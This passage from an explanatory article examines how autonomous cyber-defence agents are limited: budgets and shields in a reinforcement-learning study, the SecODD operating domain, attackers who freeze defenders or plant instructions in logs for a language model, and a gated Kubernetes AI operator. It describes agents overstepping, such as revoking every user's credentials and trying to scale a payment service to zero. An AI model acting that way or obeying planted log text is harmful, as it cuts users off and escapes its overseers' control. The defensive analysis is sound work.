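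Each agent observes which machines in its own subnets have raised an alert about a malicious process or connection, where traffic is blocked, and which phase the mission is in. It also gets an eight-bit message from each of the other four agents. It can't observe which machines the attacker actually controls. At each step it can wait, analyse a machine, remove a malicious program, place a decoy, block or allow traffic, or restore a machine, which means wiping it and reinstalling its software. Restoring a machine takes five steps, during which the machine is out of use.

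The simulator deducts points when users lose work or can't reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts operations. Scores are therefore negative, and a good one is close to zero.

The five agents share three budgets, which start afresh with each episode:

| Budget | Limit | What uses one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime | 50 | Restoring any machine |
| Firewall changes | 20 | Blocking traffic, or allowing it again |
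| Restorations without evidence | 10 | Restoring a machine when the agent sees no alert on any machine it watches |

An episode that exceeds any of these limits breaks what Silva calls the safety contract. Silva chose the values as stress tests for this simulator and says a real organisation would set its own, based on its service agreements, its rules for changes and its analysts' time.

Two of the counting rules would cause trouble in a real network. An agent that sees an alert on one machine can restore a different, healthy machine without using any of the third budget. Lifting a block also counts as a firewall change, just as setting one does, so Silva's agents can't reopen traffic that users need once they have made all 20 changes. The example agent avoids this problem because its releases don't count against its budget.

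### A price that rises during training

The agents learn by reinforcement learning. They try actions, and the training software makes those that led to better scores more likely in future. Constrained reinforcement learning adds limits, so the agents should find the behaviour with the highest average score among those that stay within budget on average.

To do this, the software puts a price on each kind of cost and adjusts it after every batch of episodes:

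new price = old price + 0.01 × (average cost − budget),

with zero as the lowest possible price. Suppose the price of a restoration starts at zero and the agents restore 350 machines per episode, with no shield to stop them. The price rises by 0.01 × (350 − 50) = 3. If they restore 120 machines per episode in the next batch, it rises by another 0.7. If they then restore only 30, it falls by 0.2.

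The penalty per restoration changes which actions the agents learn to repeat. Suppose restoring a machine earns 2 points more than the agent expected and uses one more restoration than expected. With no penalty, training makes this choice more likely. With a penalty of 3, the choice is worth 2 − 3 × 1 = −1, so training makes it less likely.

But the price responds only to averages. If agents restored nothing in half of their episodes and 100 machines in the other half, they would average 50, and the price wouldn't change even though half of the episodes went over budget. Silva acknowledges that the method controls the average number of restores, not the chance that an episode goes over budget. The theory behind the method offers guarantees under certain conditions, but neural networks that see only part of the simulated network don't meet them, so Silva measures violations instead of claiming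 a proof.

### A shield that blocks costly actions

The second mechanism works while the agents are running. Before each action, the shield checks how much of every budget remains. It allows the action if every budget the action would use has some left.

Suppose at step 300 the agents have used all 50 restorations and 12 of the 20 firewall changes. If an agent then asks to restore a server, the shield rejects the request, and the agent has to wait or do something else. It can still block traffic to the server, because eight firewall changes remain.

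Silva built two main designs on these mechanisms. The constrained team has the prices and a simple shield. The full design also tells each agent how much of every budget is left, gives extra weight in training to the worst episodes, and has a shield that ranks possible actions by the risk that would remain after them. Silva set the probabilities for this ranking by hand. A machine with both kinds of alert starts with a probability of compromise of 1. Restoring the machine lowers the probability to 0.05, and removing the malicious program lowers it to 0.3. The shield then estimates how far the attacker could spread in two moves and deducts an amount for the cost of the action.

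### How often the agents broke the downtime budget

Each main design had three training runs of 200 episodes, each with a different random seed. The unconstrained team in the table uses the same kind of network as the constrained team but was trained on the score alone.

| Defenders | Episodes | Average restorations | Episodes over 50 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 140 | 0 | 0% | −6,792 |
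| Random actions | 140 | 426.1 | 100% | −5,149 |
| Simple rules | 140 | 115.9 | 100% | −8,124 |
| Unconstrained team | 600 | 355.4 | 100% | −3,979 |
| Constrained team | 600 | 15.5 | 0.3% | −6,992 |
| Full design | 600 | 48.2 | 13.8% | −8,144 |

Silva also trained several other teams on the score alone, some of them in a single run of 100 episodes. All of them exceeded the downtime budget in every episode, and their average costs ranged from 311 to 430. The constrained team exceeded the budget twice in 600 episodes. Results were similar in two further runs of 300 episodes, where the constrained team exceeded the budget in 0.7 percent of episodes and the full design did so in 14.3 percent.

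The security results were much less encouraging. The constrained team scored about 3,000 points below the unconstrained one and slightly below a team that did nothing. The gap between the constrained team and the inactive one is small compared with the variation between episodes, but the full design was clearly worse than doing nothing. Silva argues that the loss is acceptable and even necessary, since nobody could deploy agents that always exceed their budgets. That is a fair reason to reject the unconstrained team, but it doesn't make the constrained one useful, because doing nothing also meets all three budgets and costs less to run.

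Silva also reports that the constrained team had no catastrophic episodes, meaning episodes with a high average level of alerts. The team that took no action had none either, so this measure can't show that the constrained team protected the network.

It isn't clear why the full design does so badly. Its agents may have used up their firewall changes early and then been unable to lift blocks that were keeping users from their work, but Silva doesn't test this.

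The 0.3 percent also concerns only the downtime budget. For the other two, Silva only plots the costs of the main designs. The only figures in the text come from an extra test of 100 episodes, in which a separate model watched the full design and predicted whether it would break a budget within the next 100 steps. The agents exceeded the downtime budget in 5 percent of these episodes and the budget for restorations without evidence in 8 percent. They exceeded the firewall budget in 31 percent, and made 105 changes on average against a limit of 20.

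### Why a shield didn't prevent every violation

Silva says that the shield blocks actions only after a budget has run out. In the published algorithm, all five agents choose their actions for a step, the shield checks each action against the balance at the start of that step, and the software updates the balance after all five have acted. This allows the race described earlier. If 49 restorations have been used, three simultaneous requests all pass and the total becomes 52.

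Silva never names these concurrent requests as the cause of the violations, so this explanation is an inference from the algorithm. The numbers fit it reasonably well. If every episode reaches the limit and each agent independently requests a restoration on 7.5 percent of steps, the total jumps from below 50 to above 50 in about 14 percent of episodes, close to the 13.8 percent that Silva measured. The constrained team averages 15.5 restorations, so it would rarely reach the last unit. At most five requests can share that unit, so no episode should exceed 54 if nothing else is wrong. This could be checked against Silva's logs. Making the check and subtraction a single indivisible operation would prevent these violations.

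Concurrent requests can't explain the firewall figures, because they alone could raise the total only to 24. If the 69 percent of episodes that stayed within the limit made 20 changes each, the others must have averaged about 295.

The formulas for this extra test suggest a different fault. The predicting model's shield rejects any action that would leave a budget over its limit. Once the agents have made a 21st firewall change, that is true of every action, even waiting. The shield then has to pick a substitute. Since all the candidates fail the first test equally, it mainly compares their predicted risk of breaking the downtime budget. If a firewall change has the lowest predicted risk, even by a tiny margin, the shield may choose it again and again. Silva doesn't discuss this possibility, and the actual code may differ from the formulas. A similar check should always allow actions that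 don't use up any budget, and it should never allow one that does just because the limit has already been broken.

### Learned budgets and enforced budgets

A shield limits an agent regardless of what it has learned, but it approves the first 50 restorations even if later ones would be more useful. If the agents use all 50 by step 150, they have to defend the network for the next 350 steps without restoring anything. Agents that have learned that restorations have a downside could save some for later, but they aren't guaranteed to.

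The price and the shield can also interfere with each other. The price rises when the recorded costs are over budget, but those costs include only actions the shield allowed. If the shield never lets the total exceed 54, the price can rise by at most 0.04 after each batch, compared with 3 in the example without a shield. At the full design's average of 48.2, the price would fall towards zero. The agents may therefore have learned little restraint and kept asking for restorations until the shield stopped them. The full design also penalizes each intervention by the shield, but with a weight of only 0.01.

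The constrained team's average of 15.5 is harder to explain. A penalty that falls whenever the average is below 50 wouldn't keep restorations that low, but the much smaller budget for restorations without evidence may have. Silva didn't test the penalties without the shield, or the shield without the penalties, and lists both as future work. So the study shows that the combination reduced restorations, but not how much of the reduction came from what the agents learned.

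A developer who uses both the shield and the training should count every request against the agents during training, including those the shield refuses. Otherwise the shield hides the behaviour that the training is supposed to correct.

### Changed networks and an attacker that adapts

Silva then tested the trained defenders on networks with different numbers of machines from those they had trained on. The constrained team stayed within the downtime budget in all 120 evaluation episodes and averaged 14.9 restorations, while the unconstrained team exceeded the budget every time and averaged 345.7. This is mild evidence for the learned part of the design, since the shield counts restorations the same way on any network. Silva left the full design out of this test because its method of choosing targets depended on the layout it had trained on.

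In another test, a learning attacker trained against each finished team for 20 rounds. The unconstrained team's score fell by up to 1,147 points, the constrained team's by up to 476 and the full design's by up to 541. By the last round, the constrained team was 8 points below its starting score and the full design was 680 points above its own.

Silva cautiously interprets these smaller losses as a sign of robustness. But both designs started with scores far below the unconstrained team's, so they had less to lose, and a defender that rarely acts gives an attacker few patterns to exploit. Silva tested only one trained copy of each team and reports how the test affected scores but not budgets. The test doesn't measure how well an attacker could disarm the defenders by raising false alerts until they used up their restorations.

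### Better defenders in the original challenge

In the original competition, the best entry based on hand-written rules beat the best agent that had learned by trial and error, averaging −113 against −193, according to the organisers' results, which Silva cites. The winning rules filtered out misleading events, avoided invalid actions, adapted traffic to the mission phase and restored machines selectively. Silva's own rules were much simpler. They restored a machine whenever an alert about a malicious process appeared, and they scored −8,124, nearly the worst result in this simulator.

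Learned agents had done better in an earlier round, CAGE Challenge 2, which had a smaller network and a single defender. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the most successful approach in that round was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of the agent chooses among several specialised parts.

Silva's best team averaged −3,937, far worse than any of the scores Silva cites from the original competition. Silva treats those published scores only as reference points because the software around the simulator differed. Still, the scales seem close, since *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) gives a score of −6,593 for doing nothing, within about 3 percent of Silva's figure.

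They also ran two well-trained learned defenders that had no budgets. KEEP, the learned entry that scored −193, requested 77 restorations per episode. H-MARL Expert, a later defender with a published score of about −130, requested 37. The better defender therefore stays below Silva's downtime limit of 50 restorations on average, although nobody trained it to. That average doesn't rule out single episodes above 50, and it doesn't cover firewall changes. Still, the result is strong evidence against Silva's broader conclusion that training on the score alone consistently produces harmful behaviour, and it suggests that a defender can stay within 50 restorations without losing 3,000 points.

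Silva's teams probably had too little practice. They trained for 200 or 300 episodes, but according to a comment in KEEP's training software, improvement stops at around 50,000. When Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch, its average score was about −2,210 after 500 episodes and −458 after 2,000. After 10,000, the three runs they had continued scored between −317 and −190. Agents that have barely started to learn may restore machines almost at random because they can't yet tell which restorations help. Budgets may have a very different effect on defenders that have learned to tell.

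### Requests that restore nothing

The counts in Silva's table may also overstate how many machines were out of use. An agent in this simulator can do only one thing at a time. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator discards any command sent to a busy agent and reports no error. It still deducts a point for every restoration command, including those it discards.

KEEP and H-MARL Expert normally check whether an agent is busy. With this check switched off, KEEP's restoration requests rose from 77 to 181 per episode. H-MARL Expert sent 146 useless requests per episode on top of its usual 37, while the simulator carried out exactly the same actions as before. A budget that counted H-MARL Expert's requests would have recorded nearly five times as many restorations as the agents started.

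Silva's formula charges for the action an agent submits, so it seems to count requests. If the random team had completed all 426 restorations, they would have taken 2,130 of the 2,500 steps that the five agents have between them in an episode. A team acting at random should also remove malicious programs about as often as it restores machines, and 426 removals at three steps each would take another 1,278 steps. The total of 3,408 steps is more than an episode allows, so the count almost certainly includes requests that the simulator discarded. The unconstrained team probably still restored more than 50 machines per episode, but many fewer than 355.

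A real enforcement point can return such units to the budget under the rule given earlier, once the target system confirms that it discarded the request. It should still log them, because many discarded requests show that the agent lacks information about what is already under way.

A supervisor's orders can fail to take effect in the same way. Rice and colleagues tested a scripted supervisor that could see which machines were compromised and ordered the agents to restore them, against a more aggressive attacker than the standard one. Only 60.5 percent of its orders took effect with KEEP, and 35.8 percent with H-MARL Expert. When the supervisor waited until the agent was free, about 99 percent took effect, and scores improved by 173 points with KEEP and 316 with H-MARL Expert. A person's order to release a laptop therefore needs the same confirmation as isolating one does.

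### What the simulator leaves out

Silva's three measures are proxies for the real burdens of responding. The downtime budget treats all machines alike, as the example agent's limit on targets does, although downtime matters more on some machines than on others. The number of firewall changes stands in for the work of approving them, which also varies from one change to the next.

The count of restorations without evidence is the weakest of the three, because an alert doesn't prove that a machine is compromised. The simulator's ordinary users set off false alerts by design. In the tests by Rice and colleagues, 71.6 percent of KEEP's restorations were of machines that had raised an alert, but the attacker was on the machine in only 45.6 percent. Silva's rule is even looser, since it accepts an alert on any machine in view. Silva defends it as a test of whether an action was reasonable on the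 evidence available at the time, and suggests adding verified incident records in a real deployment. An organisation needs both the test and the records, just as it needs to count harm separately from errors of judgment.

The study has one author, who provides the software and logs only on request. The full design includes a step for asking a person for help when the agents are unsure, but in the reported tests its threshold was zero, so low confidence could never trigger it. The tests therefore don't show whether asking for help would have prevented violations or improved the score.

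Silva doesn't compare any language-model agents, but quotes a score of about −2,888 for one that other researchers had tested. That score is better than any of Silva's teams achieved, but much worse than those of the well-trained learned defenders. The published results don't include the logs needed to count the agent's restorations and firewall changes, but Rice and colleagues describe a pattern in its actions. The researchers who tested it had grouped 499 of its actions from a single episode by the reasons it gave. For 101 of them, its stated reason typically mentioned that a decoy was still being set up, but it ordered an analysis anyway, which the simulator would have discarded. Its developers had left out the option to wait so that it would stay active. If a budget counts requests, a security agent that behaves this way could use it up without changing anything on the network.

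The enforced part of Silva's design is easier to apply to such agents than the learned part. An organisation that rents a language model from a supplier usually can't retrain it with a penalty for each action, but it can put a shield between the agent and the network. It could also tell the agent how much of each budget is left, as in the full design. Silva's experiment doesn't test whether a language model would then save its actions for the machines that matter most.

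## A proposed operating domain for autonomous cyber defence

A budget limits how much an agent does, but not when it should act. With all 40 isolations left, the example agent could still cut off a machine during planned maintenance. In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) propose that organisations declare in advance the conditions under which a security agent may act alone, and withdraw that authority when the conditions aren't met.

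The proposed operating domain is based on an idea from self-driving cars. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an operational design domain as the operating conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to function. These can include the surroundings, the place, the time of day and the type of road. A car approved to drive itself on one motorway in daylight is not allowed to drive itself there at night, even if it would probably manage.

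### Declaring the domain

The domain in SecODD has four dimensions: the assets an agent may act on, the time windows in which it may act, the sensitivity of the data involved, and the responses it may use. A declaration for the example agent, with invented details, could look like this:

| Dimension | The agent may act alone on | A person decides about |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | The 9,400 endpoints within its scope | The 600 servers that run logins, payments and backups |
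| Time windows | Any hour when the machine has no planned change | Machines under maintenance or migration |
| Data sensitivity | Machines with ordinary business data | Machines with payroll or medical records |
| Permitted responses | Isolating a machine, disabling an ordinary account, reversing either | Everything else |

An action must satisfy all four rows. For example, the agent may isolate a sales laptop at three in the morning, but not while the IT department is reinstalling its operating system. The table includes data sensitivity partly because an agent that investigates a machine may copy what it finds into a log or send it to the model's supplier.

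The enforcement point checks the domain first and the budget second, and an action must pass both checks. The agent therefore can't carry out a 41st isolation, even inside the domain, or touch a payroll laptop, even with budget remaining.

### Four control states

SecODD has four control states, rather than just the three needed for working normally, advising and stopping, because it separates reversible actions from high-impact ones.

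| State | What the agent may do | What can put it there |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose actions for a person to carry out | Information about planned changes is missing |
| Reversible automated | Carry out actions that it can undo, such as isolating a server | The action and its circumstances fit the declared domain |
| High-impact automated | Carry out actions with wide effects, such as revoking many users' credentials | A security supervisor and the owner of the login system both approve |
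| Halt | Change nothing | The clocks disagree or maintenance is under way, and advisory mode isn't safe enough |

The third state is automated only in that software carries out the action. Kang and colleagues require both approvals before the software changes accounts or logins at this level.

Software should make every downward move in this table automatically, and a person should approve every move back up. Kang and colleagues also want the log to show each transition, any use of emergency access and the review after a halt. They attach an identifier to every version of the model, prompts, policies and playbooks (the scripted responses the model can use), so an investigator can trace which version influenced an action. If the enforcement point compares these identifiers with the approved versions each day, it can also detect drift before anything goes wrong.

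### Can a person override the agent in time?

Kang and colleagues define a probability that a qualified person can intervene in time but report no value for it. In a related test in their audit, human control passes if 95 percent of overrides fall within a set time limit and the log contains both approvals for every high-impact action.

An organisation can measure the probability with drills. Somebody makes the agent isolate a test machine without warning, and the time runs until the person on call has reversed the action and the machine is back on the network. Suppose 19 of 20 daytime drills finish within the limit, but only 12 of 20 at night. Overall, 78 percent succeed. But the security company Sophos (2026) found that attackers deployed 88 percent of ransomware payloads outside business hours, in a report based on 661 cases. If the agent's actions follow the same pattern, the chance of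 overriding one in time is only

0.12 × 0.95 + 0.88 × 0.60 = 64 percent.

Showing through drills that overrides work reliably also takes a long time. By the calculation used earlier for clean actions, it takes 59 drills without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of overrides succeed. With weekly drills, that would take more than a year.

The time limit should depend on what the agent is doing. Waiting half an hour to release an isolated laptop is tolerable. But a program that revokes 8,000 users' credentials at 50 a second finishes in 160 seconds, so a person who needs five minutes to respond can't prevent any of it and would have to override such an action before it starts.

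In advisory mode, the time an analyst has to approve a proposal depends on how fast the attacker moves. According to CrowdStrike (2026), a vendor reporting on its own cases, the average criminal intruder in 2025 took 29 minutes to get from initial access to moving through the network, and the fastest took 27 seconds. An analyst who approves a proposal in ten minutes would be quick enough for the average intruder but not for the fastest.

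### When recovery fails

Under SecODD, an agent's authority is suspended if a rollback rehearsal fails, a recovery exceeds its time budget, or the agent repeatedly takes wrong actions on the same class of asset. The first two conditions can take effect before the agent has made any mistakes, which is their advantage over an error budget.

The recovery budget should apply to each device rather than to the average. Suppose a team rehearses releasing 20 isolated laptops, with a budget of 15 minutes each. Nineteen are back in 4 minutes, but one, which sends all its traffic through a virtual private network, takes 3 hours. The average is 12.8 minutes, so the rehearsal would pass if the budget applied to the average. If the budget applies to each laptop, the agent loses its authority to isolate laptops with that configuration until somebody fixes the release procedure, but it can still isolate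 the others.

The third rule needs a numerical limit, which, like the weekly limit on errors, should depend on how often the agent acts. A simple count of wrong actions works for critical assets that the agent seldom acts on. If an agent with a true error rate of 1 percent acts on application servers 10 times a month, suspending it after its second wrong action in a month would interrupt it in only 0.4 percent of months. The agent isolates laptops far more often, so they need the sequential test described earlier.

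### A file migration mistaken for ransomware

Kang and colleagues test the framework on two invented incidents. In the first, an agent with authority over reversible actions detects a critical application server renaming files in bulk, as ransomware does when it encrypts them. The agent isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes the account the application runs under. But the renaming was part of an approved migration, and customers lose the service.

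This incident passes three of the audit's four checks. The evidence is complete, a person could have intervened within the time limit, and the rollback works. It fails the fourth because the declared domain had no record of the migration window. Good logs and a quick rollback shorten such an outage but don't prevent it.

A change budget wouldn't have prevented it either, since the agent isolated one server. The control that would have worked is the return to advisory mode when change information is missing. The enforcement point has to distinguish three answers from the change calendar:

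| Answer from the change calendar | What the agent may do to the server |
|---|---|
| No change planned, and the calendar updated within the last 15 minutes | Isolate it, given enough evidence |
| A migration is under way | Propose isolation; an analyst compares the activity with the plan |
| No recent update, or no entry for this server | Propose isolation |

None of the rows helps if a migration is missing from an otherwise up-to-date calendar. One solution is to prevent the migration software from starting without an entry. An intruder could also enter a false migration to keep the agent from acting, so a second person should approve each entry, and an analyst should receive the alert in every case.

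The second remedy in SecODD is to require two independent signs of ransomware before containment. Bulk renaming and heavy disk use are not independent signs, because a migration causes both. An attempt to delete the backups would be better evidence, because a migration does not require deleting them. The third remedy, suspending the agent after repeated false alarms on the same class of critical asset, would help only in later incidents.

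Older software that runs scripted responses poses the same danger. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns that if nobody maintains such a system's configuration, it may mistake regular behaviour for an incident and isolate it. It says automated response is usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team.

### Clock drift and a mass lockout

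The second incident starts with maintenance that leaves some clocks wrong. Many login systems ask for a six-digit code that the user's phone calculates from a shared secret and the current time, usually in steps of 30 seconds. The server calculates its own code to compare, so if its clock is three minutes slow, it rejects correct codes. The agent mistakes the burst of failed logins for credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen passwords on many accounts, and revokes the credentials of everyone in the organisation.

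Kang and colleagues first blame the configuration, which should never have let the agent revoke all credentials. By default, they would not allow any agent to do this alone. The agent's human oversight also fails their audit, because the agent called a person only after acting. Requiring two approvals beforehand would probably have prevented the lockout, since the owner of the login system would likely have known about the maintenance. An active maintenance flag or a clock warning should also have put the agent in advisory mode or halted it.

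Even with all of that missing, the example agent's cap of 20 accounts in any 60 minutes would have limited the loss of access in the first hour to 20 of 8,000 users. As with virtual machines that share a server, the enforcement point has to count every account affected, because a single command may revoke access for all of them.

The login software could also distinguish clock drift from an attack by comparing each rejected code with the correct codes for, say, the 20 nearest time steps. A random guess matches one of them 20 times in a million. If 100 rejected codes all match the step three minutes ahead, the clock is wrong, because people who only have stolen passwords don't have valid codes.

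Kang and colleagues suggest using milder responses, such as limiting the rate of login attempts, blocking particular sources or asking for extra proof of identity, until someone has corrected the clock. If the extra proof is another time-based code, it fails for the same reason as the first code.

Clock errors can also disable the limits. If the enforcement point's clock jumps forward by an hour, every isolation in the 60-minute window seems to have expired, and the agent is allowed another 40 isolations. If the clock jumps back, an old inventory looks fresh. The enforcement point should measure intervals with a timer that counts only elapsed time, and refuse requests when this timer and the clock disagree. The AWS outage showed the need to recheck facts just before acting, but rechecking doesn't help if the software miscalculates how old they are.

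Kang and colleagues worked through both incidents on paper and describe their evaluation as analytic. The pass marks follow from each scenario's assumptions, and they have no field data from a security operations centre. They chose the failures and showed that their framework has a rule for each, so we can't tell from the exercise how often the rules would suspend an agent that was working properly. They say the thresholds still need to be calibrated against shadow-mode agents, override drills and real incidents.

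### How an attacker could freeze the defender

An attacker can try to set off any condition that suspends the agent. If the agent switches to advisory mode when telemetry is missing, an intruder can stop it from acting by cutting the telemetry. Decoys that provoke a few wrong actions can have the same effect, as described earlier.

Web browsers had a similar problem when they checked whether a site's security certificate was still valid. Most ignored the check if they couldn't reach the service that provided this information, and an attacker who could intercept the connection could often block that service too. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares this to a seat-belt that snaps when you crash. The browser failed open, whereas the agent would fail closed, but in both cases the protection disappears when someone attacks it.

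*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes an intruder who can cut, delay, replay, inject or alter telemetry on part of a network.

| Manipulation | What the agent sees | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | A machine goes silent | An alert when expected reports stop |
| Delay | Old facts arrive late | A time stamp and expiry on every report |
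| Replay | An old, healthy report looks new | A number that rises with each report |
| Inject | A healthy machine seems infected | Signed reports and a second source |

Replayed and injected reports leave no gap, so a trigger for missing telemetry never fires. They are more useful for provoking wrong actions.

Attackers can also target the people who respond to alarms. The "nuisance" adversary in *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* repeatedly sets off alarms without doing any damage, so that administrators switch them off or ignore them before the real attack. An agent that suspended itself every other night would likewise lead on-call staff to switch off or ignore its alerts.

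In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who controls at least one log that a language model reads. One of the attacker's aims is to make the model recommend action against a harmless machine, so that the organisation takes down its own service. Their design, like the manifests described earlier, restricts the model to a fixed list of actions. It also limits the number of actions per cycle and imposes a waiting period before the same rule can act on the same target again.

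They tested a filter that looks for instructions planted in the logs. It caught 189 of 200 malicious texts, compared with 50 for the model alone, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary log lines. The median check took 14 seconds instead of 0.3, so they don't recommend it for real-time control. But an attacker can also make the agent lock out users by generating several thousand real failed logins, without planting any instructions. The test didn't include attacks of this kind.

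### Reduced powers and a small reserve

The objection is much stronger against a full stop than against a reduced state, and the rules for cars reflect this. The UK government's *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests* points out that stopping in a traffic lane endangers the vehicles behind. A car with automated lane keeping therefore stops in its lane only if the driver ignores a request to take over. The European regulation's options include temporary restrictions, such as a lower maximum speed.

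A security agent's equivalent of slowing down could be the reserve of five isolations described earlier for a ledger outage. The agent can also use this reserve when telemetry is missing, provided the alert on the machine comes from a source that still works. A person has to approve the reserve in advance and store the authority where the agent's enforcement point can use it without outside help. ImperialViolet describes a similar advantage for browsers that receive lists of revoked certificates ahead of time. An attacker has to keep blocking updates from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking one check during the attack.

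The actions in the reserve should be small. *Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response* (2025) favours the smallest response that defeats an attack, because it causes less collateral damage and leaves the defender more options for the next move. *Patterns and Interactions in Network Security* (2019) notes that a filter can slow down or lower the priority of traffic it cannot classify with confidence, instead of dropping it.

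This would have worked well in the migration incident. Suppose the server renames 50 files a second. The agent limits renaming to one file a second for 30 minutes, instead of isolating the server, while somebody looks at the alert. Ransomware would reach 1,800 files in that time instead of 90,000. A migration would fall half an hour behind, and customers could keep using the service. The storage system has to enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls the server could remove a limit set on the server.

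An attacker can exhaust a reserve with five decoys. Letting the reserve refill partly solves this. One way to do so is a leaky bucket. Each action adds one unit to a bucket that holds 10, one unit drains away every five minutes, and the software refuses an action when there is no room for it. If an attacker provokes one action a minute, the bucket fills after about 12 minutes. From then on the agent can answer only one attack in five, which is still better than none. The refills still have to count against the daily cap.

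Nobody has a general rule for setting these numbers. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (2026) tested a system that replaces an attacked copy of a web application with a clean one. The system coped with a repeated attack that installed cryptocurrency-mining software. But the experts the system's developers consulted found a vast number of cases that each needed a slightly different way to restrain the defence. The study calls this the suppression dilemma and leaves it as an open research question.

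### Telling an attack from a fault

Independent telemetry makes the agent harder to freeze because the intruder has to stop two systems from reporting at once. If a laptop's sensor stops reporting while the firewall still records traffic from the laptop, somebody or something has disabled the sensor. If the traffic stops too, the laptop is probably off. Deepwatch's *When the Lights Go Out* also recommends network monitoring that raises an alert when a sensor suddenly stops reporting.

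Two sources aren't independent if one administrator account can switch off both, or if the same software interprets them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that a chain of tools built on one family of models behaves predictably, which helps an attacker. The organisation also needs to know the permanent gaps in its monitoring. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a company that collects logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers. An agent set to expect reports from all 12 would stay in advisory mode permanently, and one set to expect only 10 could miss an attack on the other two.

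Data often goes missing for reasons unrelated to attackers. Sophos reports that cases with missing logs doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls keep logs for only seven days by default and others for 24 hours. This finding concerns old logs rather than live reports, but it is a good reason not to treat every gap as an attack.

### The expected cost of freezing

Suppose a third of the endpoints stop reporting at two in the morning and a person can take over after 30 minutes. If an attacker caused the gap, malware infects one machine every two minutes, and each infection costs $4,000. All of these figures are invented. The agent has three options:

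- **Stop.** An attack infects 15 machines and costs $60,000. A fault costs nothing.
- **Continue with full powers.** The agent holds an attack to 5 infections, or $20,000. Because its information is poor, its wrong actions cost another $15,000 whether or not there is an attack.
- **Use only the reserve.** The agent holds an attack to 9 infections, or $36,000, and wrong isolations add $500 in either case.

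If p is the probability that an attacker caused the gap, the expected losses are $60,000 × p for stopping, $15,000 + $20,000 × p for continuing, and $500 + $36,000 × p for the reserve.

| Probability of an attack | Stop | Continue | Reserve only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $600 | $15,200 | $860 |
| 20% | $12,000 | $19,000 | $7,700 |
| 50% | $30,000 | $25,000 | $18,500 |
| 95% | $57,000 | $34,000 | $34,700 |

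Stopping costs less than continuing below 37.5 percent, but using the reserve costs less than either from about 2 to 91 percent. The weakest assumption is that five isolations prevent six infections. If they prevented none, using the reserve would cost $500 more than stopping, so the organisation risks little by allowing it.

The probability is hard to estimate. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) cites surveys in which 20 to 32 percent of security alerts were false, which would put p at 68 percent or more if gaps in telemetry behaved like other alerts. They probably don't, and the large environment mentioned earlier had a far higher share of false alerts, so such surveys are a poor guide to any one organisation. Counting an organisation's own gaps by cause gives a better estimate. If faults cause 12 gaps a year and attackers cause one every four years, p is 0.25 / 12.25,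 or about 2 percent, and stopping costs about the same as using the reserve.

That count changes once attackers learn how the agent behaves. If a telemetry gap always stops the agent, attackers will routinely cut telemetry first. Three such attacks a year would raise p to 3 / 15, or 20 percent, and stopping would then cost $4,300 more per gap than the reserve. Adopting a policy that looks right on last year's record can therefore make it wrong, because attackers adapt to it.

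### When many agents need a person at once

Every reduced state relies on somebody taking over, and one cause can make many agents need the same people at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's self-driving taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also took down mobile networks, and that hundreds of stopped taxis could get in the way during an earthquake or a fire.

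A company that runs security agents for 50 customers could have the same trouble if its telemetry service failed. If each agent in advisory mode makes four proposals an hour and an analyst needs five minutes to review each one, the company needs 17 analysts working at once. Few companies have that many on duty at night, when most ransomware arrives, according to Sophos. The reserve removes some of this work because each agent can carry out its five most urgent isolations without sending them to the queue. The company should also be able to call its analysts without using the network under attack. A drill that puts all 50 agents in advisory mode on the same night would show how long the queue gets.

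## An AI operator on a Kubernetes cluster, and permissions that build up

Companies also use AI agents to run their own software, often on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Staff tell its central API server what should be running, for example six copies of a payment service, and Kubernetes starts or stops copies until the cluster matches.

An agent that operates a cluster reads logs, restarts failing services and changes how many copies of a service run. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design that puts every limit outside the language model, so the limits are meant to hold even if an attacker fully controls the agent. The paper reports no measurements of how often the checks stop harmful actions or how much they slow the agent, but it includes its main rules in full, so readers can check what they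 would allow. A security agent on the same cluster would go through the same checks.

### Two checks on one request

The agent has no network route to the API server. It can reach the model, the DNS service, and a gateway. The gateway connects to tool servers, small programs that hold the credentials and make the changes. For each call, the gateway sends a policy engine the agent's and user's identities, the tool's name, and the call's arguments. The policy engine applies written rules to allow the call, deny it, or refer it to a person.

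The rules have to cover a tool's arguments because the same tool can do both useful and harmful things. Kubernetes' ordinary permissions can control whether an agent can change the number of copies of a program, but they can't allow three copies and forbid zero.

Suppose the agent is looking for spare memory and wrongly concludes that nobody uses checkout, a service in the production payments namespace (a named division of the cluster). It therefore asks to reduce the number of running copies of checkout to zero.

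1. The gateway confirms which agent is calling and passes the request to the policy engine.
2. The policy engine finds the rule that forbids scaling a service to zero, and the gateway refuses the call. It doesn't offer the request to a person for approval.
3. Now suppose somebody has deleted that rule by mistake. The request then counts as an ordinary production change, so it waits for an engineer, who approves it without noticing the zero. A tool server sends it to the API server.
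4. The API server checks whether the tool server may change services in this namespace. It may.
5. The API server then applies its admission policy, a set of rules about the content of a change. These also forbid agents to scale a service to zero, and the API server rejects the request.

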